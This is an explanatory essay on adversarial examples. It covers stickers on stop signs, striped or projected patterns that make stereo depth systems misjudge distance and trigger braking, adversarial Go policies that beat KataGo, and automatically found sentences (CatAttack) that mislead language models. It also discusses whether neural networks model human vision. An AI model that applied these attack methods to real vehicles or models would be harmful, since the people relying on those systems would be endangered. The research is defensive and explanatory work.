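Kevin Eykholt and colleagues described the best-known attack on road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier of American road signs labelled it as a speed-limit sign in every picture taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

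A perturbation designed for one photograph often fails when the camera moves. Eykholt's team therefore searched for a set of stickers that worked across many photographs of the sign from different distances and angles. They confined the changes to a few rectangles so the result looked like vandalism.

The sign and the car were real, but the researchers had trained the classifier themselves and gave it pictures already cropped to the sign, and its output did not control the car. The experiment shows that an attack can still work when the viewpoint changes. Testing whether it would make a car drive through a junction without stopping requires a complete driving system, which combines many frames and may also use a map.

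### Stripes that change the judged distance

Some vehicles, drones and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. An object appears in slightly different places in the two pictures, and the shift is larger for nearer objects:

distance = F × B / shift,

where F is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. To find the shift, the system takes a small part of the left picture and looks for the best match in the right one.

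*DepthVanish* (2025) explains that a pattern repeating every s pixels matches almost equally well at the true shift and at shifts that differ from it by s, 2s or 3s. For example, if two cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match about as well, which would put it at 15 or 7.5 metres.

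Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system then estimated that part of that vehicle was closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in a range of sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

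A small pattern can fool a system that estimates distance, but its design matters. In one test for *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern hardly affected the estimate, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. Adding regular gaps between the repeated textures, which gave the patch a striped look, made the attack much stronger.

Two other studies from 2025 also took attacks on stereo cameras into the physical world. In the tests for *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a ground vehicle drove towards two patches from 10 metres away and stopped at 2 metres, recording about 144 pairs of images each time. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture for an object's surface, designed to make the object's estimated depth merge with that of its background.

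The table shows how far each experiment went beyond digital images.

| Work | What the researchers altered | Real equipment | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stickers on a stop sign | Sign, and a camera in a moving car | The classifier's label |
| *DepthVanish* | Striped patch | Commercial depth camera | Judged distance |
| *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* | Patterned patches | Ground vehicle with two cameras | Judged distance |
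| *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* | Camouflage texture on an object | Pictures from stereo cameras | Judged distance; missed obstacles and faulty routes in a driving system |
| University of Florida | Pattern projected onto a vehicle | Vehicle and sensors at a test site | Judged distance, and whether the error could trigger braking |

Rampazzi points out that such errors "can also happen naturally", for example when a camera faces a fence with regular stripes. An attacker who projects a pattern exploits an ambiguity that already exists on ordinary streets. Only records from normal driving could show how often fences make cars brake.

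The Florida result is poor evidence about machine intelligence, because conventional algorithms have the same weakness. The weakness comes from matching two pictures to judge distance, which people also do. A repeating wallpaper pattern can seem nearer or farther than it is when a person matches the wrong repeats between the two eyes' views. People seldom misjudge a fence this way, because they can also use its size, its surroundings and their own movement.

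The team's defences also address the matching problem rather than just adding more striped pictures to the training data. One change lets conventional algorithms recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches. Another changes the AI models so they can respond differently to such patterns. The researchers tested these defences in simulation and with a real vehicle.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

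In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program built on a neural network, plays far better than any person. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although human amateurs easily beat that opponent (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

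The attacking program learned by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and was rewarded only for winning. Programs like KataGo choose their moves by exploring how the game might continue, assuming the other side would play as they do. The attacking program instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training therefore favoured positions that KataGo misjudged, even if they would have lost against any other player.

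The team's first attacker won by making KataGo end the game too early under a strict scoring rule, which some players dismissed as a technicality. A later one won by capturing stones. It let KataGo form a closed ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and filled the empty points beside it. KataGo kept rating itself almost certain to win until it was too late to save the ring.

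The ring attack could beat KataGo even when the program searched at 10 million visits (roughly, positions examined) per move. KataGo's network guides this search, so if the network rates the ring as safe, the search hardly ever tries the moves that would save it.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then learned to carry out the attack by hand. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one program based on KataGo, without computer help during play, and also beat other superhuman programs. The attack transfers between programs, as many adversarial images do between networks, but it involves nothing too faint for people to perceive, and a person can understand it well enough to use it.

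KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, adding positions from the attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained new attackers against the improved versions. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, at 4,096 visits per move. The developer then added positions from that attack and another. A further attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, at 65,536 visits per move.

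To test whether KataGo's convolutional design caused the weakness, the researchers trained a Go program built on a vision transformer. It also lost to ring attacks.

The defences reduced the success rate from the original 97%, and they may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But an opponent that loses to amateurs should almost never beat a superhuman program, and one still won 56% of games. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the shapes inside the new rings make little difference to the best play, and people handle all of them easily. KataGo seems to have learned about rings like those in its training games without learning a general rule for when a ring is in danger. Similarly, Gilmer's network for telling two spheres apart got a perfect test score even though most of its parameters were wrong.

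These win rates don't measure how often KataGo misjudges a ring against an ordinary opponent. Large rings are rare in normal play, so even a long record of wins over strong players revealed little about this weakness.

### Irrelevant sentences in questions

Someone who understands a question should be able to ignore irrelevant remarks. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) describes an early case of a program that failed to do this. The program answered questions by choosing operations such as "next", "last" and "minimum". The researchers found which words led it to choose each operation, then added phrases containing those words to the questions without changing their meaning. Together, four such phrases cut the program's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%.

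Adding equally empty phrases made from words that had little influence on the program reduced accuracy only to 27.1%. The large drop was therefore due mainly to particular words, not to the extra length.

Language models have improved greatly since then, but in 2024 they were still easy to distract. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The remarks lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by up to 65% for the weakest and by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step.

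The remarks in *GSM-Symbolic* sounded relevant to the problems, but generic sentences can also mislead models. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues published CatAttack, an automated search for sentences that would mislead a model when added to almost any mathematics problem. The sentences it found include a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives and a suggestion of a wrong number as the possible answer. The search used DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, but the sentences also roughly tripled the rate of wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model.

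How much a tripled error rate matters depends on the starting rate. If a model's error rate rises from 2% to 6%, it still solves 94 problems out of 100 with the sentence about cats attached. CatAttack also kept the sentences that caused the most errors, so its results don't show how much a random irrelevant sentence matters. *GSM-Symbolic* comes closer to measuring that, because its remarks weren't selected for their success against a particular model.

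Neither test proves that people would do better. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most combined the numbers to get an answer. Like the models that subtracted the small kiwis, they seem to have treated every number in a school problem as one they had to use.

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, so the old error rates don't apply to current models. *GSM-Symbolic* also tested whether models could still solve a problem after its names and numbers had changed. Google's 2026 exam repeats that kind of test with current models, and close variants of an easy question can still produce different results.

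### Easy questions and the need to be right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variations. The variations change details such as the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

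The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions are grouped into families of four, and all five models reached 100% on the lenient family score when they had four tries. The strictest score requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries. The five models averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best of them, which Faisal identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

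A single error in 16 answers fails the whole family, so the strict score is bound to be lower. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would answer a whole family correctly only about 61% of the time. The actual average was 86%, so the errors cluster. In families with any errors, the leading models must have given about three wrong answers out of 16 on average.

An image classifier like the one in the panda example makes the same mistake each time it receives the same altered picture, but a language model may get a question wrong on one try and right on the next. The leading models evidently could answer these questions, but not reliably. The difference between being unable to answer and answering unreliably may matter little to someone who wants to use a model in a hospital or a warehouse.

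The exam draws on both chance discoveries of failures and a deliberate search for them. Kelly and colleagues chose its topics by starting from mistakes that users had posted on social media. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks of this kind, so future versions may rely more on search.

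This filter probably makes the error rate higher than it would be on easy questions in general. It also affects the comparison with people, because the researchers kept questions that models had failed and people could easily solve, but did not collect a matching set of questions that people fail. However, the five models used for filtering dated from the first half of 2026, so the exam may miss weaknesses that only newer models have.

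Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra time to reason helped much less with these questions than with those that used text or symbols, which would make sense if the error came early. A model can check a sum by doing it again, but if it has failed to register the steam over one of the mugs, it can't recover that detail by thinking longer about the number of mugs.

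### Words made of moving dots

In July 2026, Eric Lu of the font company Mixfont released a tool that hides a short message in a video of moving dots. According to Popular Science, the dots inside the letters move up the screen while the others move down. People see the letters because dots that move together seem to belong together. The letters can't be seen in any single frame.

Mixfont presents *Ghost Font* (2026) as text that people can read but leading AI models can't. Each video also contains a faint decoy message. Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, among the strongest models at the time, reported the decoy as the answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single frame, worked for 19 minutes and then reported a message that wasn't there.

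A still frame is an unfair test, because a person couldn't read the moving message from one either. Mixfont says that even with the whole video, the models struggled until someone told them the technique. But early users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol worked out without help that motion defined the letters, and extracted the message in about 14 minutes. Claude Fable extracted it after a user suggested a standard set of image-processing tools.

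All the background dots move by the same amount between one frame and the next, so a simple program can estimate that movement, shift the second frame back, and subtract it from the first. The background nearly cancels out, leaving bright areas in the shape of the letters. Averaging the result over a few pairs of frames makes the words legible.

Ghost Font therefore no longer defeats a capable model that can write and run its own programs, and by these accounts it didn't do so reliably even in its first month. It can still defeat a model that receives only still frames or is fooled by the decoy. It is also a weak example of a task that is easy for people, since Lu admits that it is "pretty hard for humans to read" and some early users could hardly make out the message.

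More careful tests show that the underlying weakness is real. For *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) made 451 videos whose words, objects and moving scenes were visible only through the motion of noise. People identified 98% of them. Every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, used the same principle to design a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated programs. Each of its 600 three-second videos hid a string of characters, a rotating object or a moving human figure among drifting dots, and each had six possible answers. Thirty people averaged 99.6% correct. Ten models operating a web browser averaged between 13.8% and 16.8%, about chance, and the best result for any agent was 20.8%.

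To find the cause, the researchers removed the background dots and kept everything else the same. Accuracy on the strings of characters rose to at least 96% for seven of the ten models, so these models could read the characters when they didn't have to separate them from the background. The human figures consisted of a few moving points of light, from which people easily recognise an action such as walking. Even without the background dots, the best model identified only 29.5% of the actions.

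The browser agents worked from screenshots, which record little or none of the motion. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the models ten frames per second of video, the best score was still only 20.9%. The models didn't recover the shapes even though the frames contained the movement and a short program could have compared them.

The models in that test, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were several months old when the study appeared in September 2026. They worked from the images directly, whereas the slightly newer models in the Ghost Font reports used programming tools. A model that fails a perceptual task when working directly can still solve it by calculation.

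Failure at this task is also weak evidence about general ability. Upadhyay and colleagues cite work by Tangemann and colleagues in which a simple model of the brain's motion-sensitive cells matched people at picking out shapes made of moving dots, while 40 deep networks designed to measure motion failed. The simple model succeeded because it has the right kind of filter for the task, not because it is more intelligent than GPT-5.4.

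### The same generation of systems at its best

Four days before Google published its exam of easy questions, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

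In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Golden (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Other models are similarly capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can work out without instructions. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 chose games that were easy for people and hard for machines, but machines have now caught up on them.

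The proof and the coffee mug result come from very different conditions, so neither has to be misleading. Alpöge guided the work on the proof, and Lean rejected any step that did not follow. On the exam, the model must answer immediately, with no tools and no second attempt. Kelly and colleagues set these limits so that the scores would reflect the model rather than the software around it.

Checking each step makes a model much more likely to complete a long task correctly. Suppose a model gets each step right 97% of the time, about as often as the leading models answer the easy questions correctly, and its errors are independent. Without checks, it would complete 100 steps without an error only about 5% of the time. If a checker catches every error and the model may try each step up to four times, the chance rises to about 99.99%.

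A model that is unreliable on small tasks can therefore do extraordinary things in a field where a computer can recognise a correct answer. Go has no such check for mid-game positions, so KataGo's search relied on the same network that had misjudged the ring. There is also no such check for answers about a picture of coffee mugs. Asking the model several times and comparing its answers would catch an occasional mistake, but not one it makes on most tries.

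## Whether neural networks are good scientific models of the human mind

The simple model of motion-sensitive cells that outperformed 40 deep networks on moving dots can't recognise a cat in a photograph. Many of psychology's older models of vision likewise account for particular experiments but can't identify the object in an ordinary picture. Neural networks can, and many vision scientists now use them as models of how people recognise objects. Critics reply that a network can give the same answers as a person, and even match recordings from the brain, while working in a different way.

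### Predicting answers and brain activity

In 2017, the last year of the ImageNet contest, 29 of the 38 competing teams exceeded 95% accuracy. No earlier kind of model had come close to people at classifying images. Networks also predict which pictures people will get wrong and how long they will take to answer. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, call these predictions "far from perfect" but better than those of rival models.

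Networks predict brain activity too. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an influential 2014 study in which networks that recognised objects better also tended to be better at predicting how neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex would fire. The researchers had optimised their network to recognise objects, not to imitate neurons. Zhang (2026) says that such results reinforced the idea that people and animals share the visual processing behind object recognition.

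Researchers compare networks with brains in two main ways. One method finds the weighted sum of a network's units that best predicts each neuron's response to the same pictures. The other, called representational similarity analysis, measures how differently the brain responds to the two pictures in every pair, does the same for the network, and correlates the two lists of differences. If a monkey's neurons respond similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a car, a network that works the same way should show the same pattern. A public benchmark called Brain-Score combines comparisons of the first kind with tests of behaviour to rank networks by their similarity to the brain.

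Golan and colleagues add that a network specifies every step of its computation and accepts any image, so it makes a definite prediction about each one. A theory stated only in words usually doesn't make such predictions. Researchers could not have built metamers or controversial stimuli without models that do.

### Good predictions from the wrong features

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues accept that networks predict well but deny that this makes them good models. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, but nobody could learn about the gears from that prediction.

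The pictures in most benchmarks differ in many ways at once. Faces share a shape, but they also share colours and textures, so a network that responds to texture might predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely instead on controlled experiments, which change one factor at a time. Brain-Score includes data from a study that altered pictures in 17 different ways, but it averages the results, so researchers can't tell from the final score which alterations a network handles as people do.

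Marin Dujmović and colleagues tested how misleading such scores can be. They added a small patch of pixels to photographs from a study of macaque monkeys, with the patch's position depending on the category of the object. A network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by the patch. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to compare the network's activity with that of the monkeys' neurons.

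A simplified example shows how a network's activity could match a monkey's. Suppose the monkey's neural responses differ by 1 between a cat and a dog, 4 between a cat and a car, and 5 between a dog and a car. Suppose also that the dogs' patch is at the left edge of the picture, with the cats' patch 10 pixels to the right of it and the cars' patch 50 pixels to the right of it. The distances between the patches are then 10, 40 and 50 pixels, in the same proportions as the neural differences. A network whose activity changed in proportion to the patch's position would match the monkey's pattern perfectly while using only the patch.

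When the researchers arranged the patches to suit the monkeys' responses, the network scored almost as well as networks trained on natural photographs, but its score fell under other arrangements. Moving the patches did not affect a network that had trained without them.

Ordinary photographs don't contain such patches, and the researchers used the monkey data to decide where to put them. The experiment shows that a network can get a high score with a strategy unlike an animal's, but not that ordinary networks do this. Texture is a more realistic candidate for a misleading clue, because an object's texture and shape appear together in nearly every photograph.

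Other results suggest that a fairly good score is easy to get. Bowers and colleagues cite a study in which untrained networks, which can't identify anything, often predicted brain activity reasonably well. They also point out that the rankings depended on little data. When they wrote, Brain-Score's comparison with the inferior temporal cortex used three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network ranked in the top 10 on one set of recordings from the first stage of the visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another.

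*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), from the Kempner Institute, reports that leading networks that predict neurons' activity equally well can still differ in how well they control it. This supports critics' doubts about prediction scores, but it also helps defenders of these networks as models of the mind, because it gives researchers a way to tell better networks from worse ones.

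### Texture and shape

In the best-known controlled experiment, published in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and neural networks recognize objects by shape or texture. They used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and almost always named the object that matched the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the one that matched the texture, with a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8% depending on their design.

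Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, explain how researchers score this test:

shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture).

A network that named the shape for 20 images out of 100, the texture for 60 and something else for 20 would have a shape bias of 25%. The formula leaves out answers that name neither the shape nor the texture, so a network could name the shape for 8 images, the texture for 2 and something else for 90, and still have a shape bias of 80%. Newer networks have a more human-like shape bias, but they don't necessarily recognise shapes well.

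In other experiments, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) disrupted the overall shape of objects but preserved their local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. York University describes a later study in which objects taken apart and put back together wrongly, called "Frankensteins", also confused people but not networks.

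In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger comparison in *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they tested people and more than 200 networks, which differed widely in design and training. The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind was filled with rows of small objects, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline.

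None of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern of success and failure across these conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, all of them did worse than people. Some of their mistakes were strange by human standards, such as classifying cats as a "crossword puzzle", according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mensch besser als KI* (2026).

Researchers disagree about whether different training would solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on pictures whose textures no longer indicated the category, and these networks classified the elephant-skinned cat as a cat. In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained further on faces without texture could also recognise textured ones, while those trained further on ordinary photographs could hardly recognise faces from their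 geometry alone. Doshi (2025) reports that standard networks don't join aligned edges into long contours as people do, but can learn to. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues instead that texture bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data won't remove it.

The retrained networks are good evidence that training affects the choice between shape and texture. But a network that prefers shape when the two conflict won't necessarily recognise a bare silhouette as well as people do, and He's team found no network that could. People also seem to acquire their preference differently. Wichmann and Geirhos cite a study in which people who learned to sort unfamiliar objects relied on shape even though texture was the better clue. A network that uses shape only because its training pictures made texture useless may match people's answers without explaining why people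 give them.

### Networks as a language for hypotheses

In their reply to Bowers and colleagues, Golan and colleagues agree that psychologists have found many effects that current networks don't explain, but deny that these failures refute neural networks in general. A network can in principle approximate any computation, so no experiment could refute the general claim that the brain works like a neural network. Golan and colleagues therefore describe networks as a language for stating hypotheses. An experiment can refute a specific hypothesis, such as that a network of a certain design, trained on certain pictures, will recognise silhouettes as people do. In effect, the 2026 study refuted more than 200 such hypotheses.

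They also point out that failures have led to better networks. The discovery of texture bias prompted new training methods, and adversarial examples prompted research on robustness. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that there is evidence against every theory from the start, so scientists should compare theories rather than discard each one at its first failure. On this view, a research programme is healthy as long as it keeps producing new hypotheses to test.

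If this defence is right that one network's failure doesn't count against networks in general, then one network's success at predicting how neurons respond doesn't count in their favour either. The defence treats networks as a language for describing models, and a language can be useful but can't be an accurate or inaccurate model of vision. So anyone who calls networks the best current models must say which networks they mean and which rivals they have compared them with.

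The two sides also disagree about how to judge rival theories. Other things being equal, Golan and colleagues prefer a model that predicts responses to any image to one that explains a single effect. Bowers and colleagues object that tests on photographs exclude theories such as Irving Biederman's recognition by components, which describes objects as arrangements of simple solid parts. Biederman's theory accounts for a range of experimental results but can't take a photograph as input. A network is a reasonable choice for predicting people's answers to new pictures, though Biederman's theory may explain more about why people can recognise a line drawing.

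Wichmann and Geirhos think both positions are partly right. They distinguish statistical models, which only need to predict the right output for each input, from mechanistic models, whose parts correspond to causes. They regard current networks as statistical models at best, because nobody can yet usefully explain how hundreds of thousands of units produce an answer. A smaller network might be easier to explain, and Diamond (2026) reports that Benjamin Cowley and colleagues have published compact network models of the visual cortex.

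Even as statistical models of how people quickly name objects, the networks that Wichmann and Geirhos reviewed had clear faults. Most networks that correctly labelled 70% to 80% of ordinary ImageNet photographs labelled fewer than 20% correctly when researchers searched for viewpoints that would confuse them. In another study, people identified 50% to 60% of pictures with so much random noise that three networks did no better than chance. By 2021, networks trained on at least 14 million images were nearly as accurate as people on distorted pictures. But even the best networks' errors matched people's only about half as closely as people's errors matched one another's.

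Wichmann and Geirhos emphasise that their verdict, "promising" but not yet adequate, applies only to the networks of the time. Networks have since improved in some abilities. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) evaluated a new class of networks, trained on sequences of images from several viewpoints and information about the viewer's movement. These were the first networks to match people's accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception.

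Researchers can also train networks on human judgements. Bernstein Network describes AligNet, a method from Google DeepMind and several German institutions that builds the structure of human concepts into image networks and brings them closer to human perception. This may make the networks more useful, but it weakens them as explanations, because a network that agrees with people after learning from their judgements doesn't explain how people came to judge that way.

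A network might also be a better model of some parts of the mind than of others. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, reports that monkeys could sort new pictures by many rules, such as animate versus inanimate, but failed with categories that depend on human culture. They behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. Such a network may be a reasonable model of the vision people share with monkeys, but a poor one of what people know about the things they see.

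### What a system knows and what it does

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that some differences in behaviour reveal little about the mind or the machine. He treats this as a separate question from whether machines are intelligent. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has made a slip, whereas one who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

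Psychologists who study infants and animals try to design tests that separate what their subjects understand from what their bodies can do. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies an object floating in the air, they looked at it for longer, as if surprised. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to speak because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar.

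A network can be very confident in its label for a fooling image. Suppose it must choose one of 1,000 labels for a meaningless pattern of bars. Its raw scores are 14 for "crossword puzzle", 8 for "chainlink fence" and 0 for each of the other labels. To turn these scores into confidences, the usual formula raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This gives "crossword puzzle" a confidence of 99.7%.

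If we add the option "this is not an object" and the network gives it a score of 16, with the other scores unchanged, the network's answer becomes "not an object" with 88% confidence, and "crossword puzzle" drops to 12%. In this case, the network had already distinguished the pattern from an object, but the original list had no label for that. If the new option had scored only 5, the answer would still have been "crossword puzzle" with more than 99% confidence, so the missing label would not explain the mistake.

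Only an experiment can show which case applies. Nguyen and colleagues gave their digit-reading network such an option, but new images still fooled it. Like Nim, it failed even after researchers had removed an obvious obstacle. The missing option also doesn't explain why other networks called cats crossword puzzles, because the correct answer was "cat".

The choice of test pictures can also make a comparison unfair. In one study, researchers chose how to crop pictures of objects by testing people. People's ability to recognise an object dropped sharply when the picture was cropped slightly below a critical size, while networks got worse gradually. The researchers concluded that people relied on distinct features in a way that networks did not. But when Funke and colleagues chose the crops by testing a network, its accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

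Firestone also gives an example of what seems to be a real difference in competence. In 2018, researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. In one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Poor eyesight can't explain why people did better, and neither can the answer options, since people and networks had the same two. The result applies to those networks and that way of training them, not to every later system.

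### Can the distinction excuse invisible perturbations?

Firestone applies the same reasoning to invisible perturbations. A network receives the exact numbers in an image, but a person sees the image on a screen, through eyes that blur fine detail. The perturbation may be lost before it reaches the brain, in which case people's failure to respond to it is not evidence about how their minds process images. This is certainly true of the published panda picture, which doesn't contain the perturbation at all.

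But this explains only why people's answer stays the same, not why the network's answer changes. GoogLeNet could still have answered "panda", because the label was on its list and the image still contained almost everything that had let it recognise the animal. Receiving more detail than a person does is not a handicap. Someone with excellent hearing may notice a faint hum on a telephone line but should still understand the caller.

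Elsayed and colleagues made adversarial changes large enough for people to see, which helps test a possible defense of the network, that people would make the same mistake if they could see the perturbation. People with plenty of time usually still named the original object. The changes did sway people who had to hurry, but Wichmann and Geirhos point out that the experiment used only similar categories and was so hard that people were right only about 75% of the time even without the changes.

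Another test is to give the network something more like human eyesight. Firestone cites studies in which networks became more robust when researchers gave them vision that was sharp at the centre and blurred at the edges, as in the eye, or added a layer that imitated the first stage of the visual cortex. Differences in eyesight therefore probably explain part of the contrast between people and networks, but not all of it, since people can still name the object when they can see the perturbation.

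Wichmann and Geirhos have proposed the "crocodile conjecture", which is that changing each colour value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% can never make people classify it as a crocodile. Changes that small can make an ordinary network do so. They ask that any attempt to refute the conjecture show people the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and let them choose between "bananas" and "crocodile". One convincing example in people would refute it, but failed searches are weaker evidence for it, because nobody can search a human brain's responses as thoroughly as a network's.

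### Findings against all networks and findings against present ones

Texture bias, poor recognition of silhouettes and sensitivity to tiny perturbations are evidence against the networks that have these faults, but such failures cannot show that every possible network would be a poor model of the human mind. Wichmann and Geirhos explain that one successful network proves a task is possible, while a network that fails might have succeeded with a different design, different data or a different training goal.

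A failure shared by many different networks is more informative than a failure of one. If researchers test only AlexNet, the failure may be specific to its outdated design. He and colleagues tested more than 200 networks, so the cause is more likely to be something most of them share. To find it, researchers would have to change one part of the design or training at a time, just as they change one feature of a picture at a time.

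A mathematical proof can apply to a whole class of networks. Wichmann and Geirhos mention a proof that networks built from one very common type of unit are almost always overconfident about some of their errors. Kayyam's claim about convolutional networks would also apply to a whole class if someone proved it, but not to other designs. Wichmann and Geirhos reject another general claim, that some tasks require feedback connections like those in the brain. Any network that runs its feedback loop a fixed number of times has an equivalent without loops, with an extra set of layers for each pass.

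The objection to prediction scores applies to every network, including future ones. Even if a network predicted every human answer in a benchmark, researchers would still need controlled experiments to find out whether it used the same features as people.

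## Whether the failures show an alien intelligence or none

A network that recognises cats by their texture is a poor model of human vision, but it could still be intelligent in some other way. Critics of neural networks cite adversarial examples as evidence that the networks understand nothing, while some philosophers see in them an intelligence unlike ours. The two camps mostly accept the same experiments but disagree about what it takes to have a concept and to be intelligent.

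### The deficit argument, step by step

When Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, they inferred that classifiers do not learn "the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct labels. They did not spell out how a wrong answer shows this. A full version of the argument needs something like these steps:

1. Anyone who has the concept of a panda applies it correctly in a plain case.
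2. The altered photograph is a plain case of a panda.
3. The network calls it a gibbon.
4. So the network does not have the concept of a panda.
5. A system that lacks the concepts behind its answers is not intelligent.
6. So the network is not intelligent.

Goodfellow and colleagues stopped at step 4. Critics who go on to step 6 hold what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a standard interpretation of adversarial examples.

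In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) made a related charge of "overattribution", a term from animal psychology for crediting an animal with more understanding than its behaviour shows. His example was a DeepMind program that had learned to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular video claimed that the program "realizes" that the best technique is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that the program did not know what a wall or a tunnel was. A more advanced program failed when researchers at the AI company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or added a wall in the middle of the screen.

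Marcus found the same superficiality in language. He cites a test by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which sixteen systems answered questions about short passages. Adding a distracting sentence to each passage cut their average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel present overattribution, the charge that people credit AI systems with understanding they lack, as a response to adversarial examples. Marcus mentions adversarial attacks on game-playing programs, but he relies mainly on programs that failed at Breakout when the paddle was moved or a wall was added. These failures are better evidence than the misclassified panda, because a person can see the changes and a player who understood the game would soon adjust to them. Still, they count only against the programs that failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since mastered a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, so a charge that was right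 about the Breakout programs may not apply to later systems.

### Whether having a concept rules out plain mistakes

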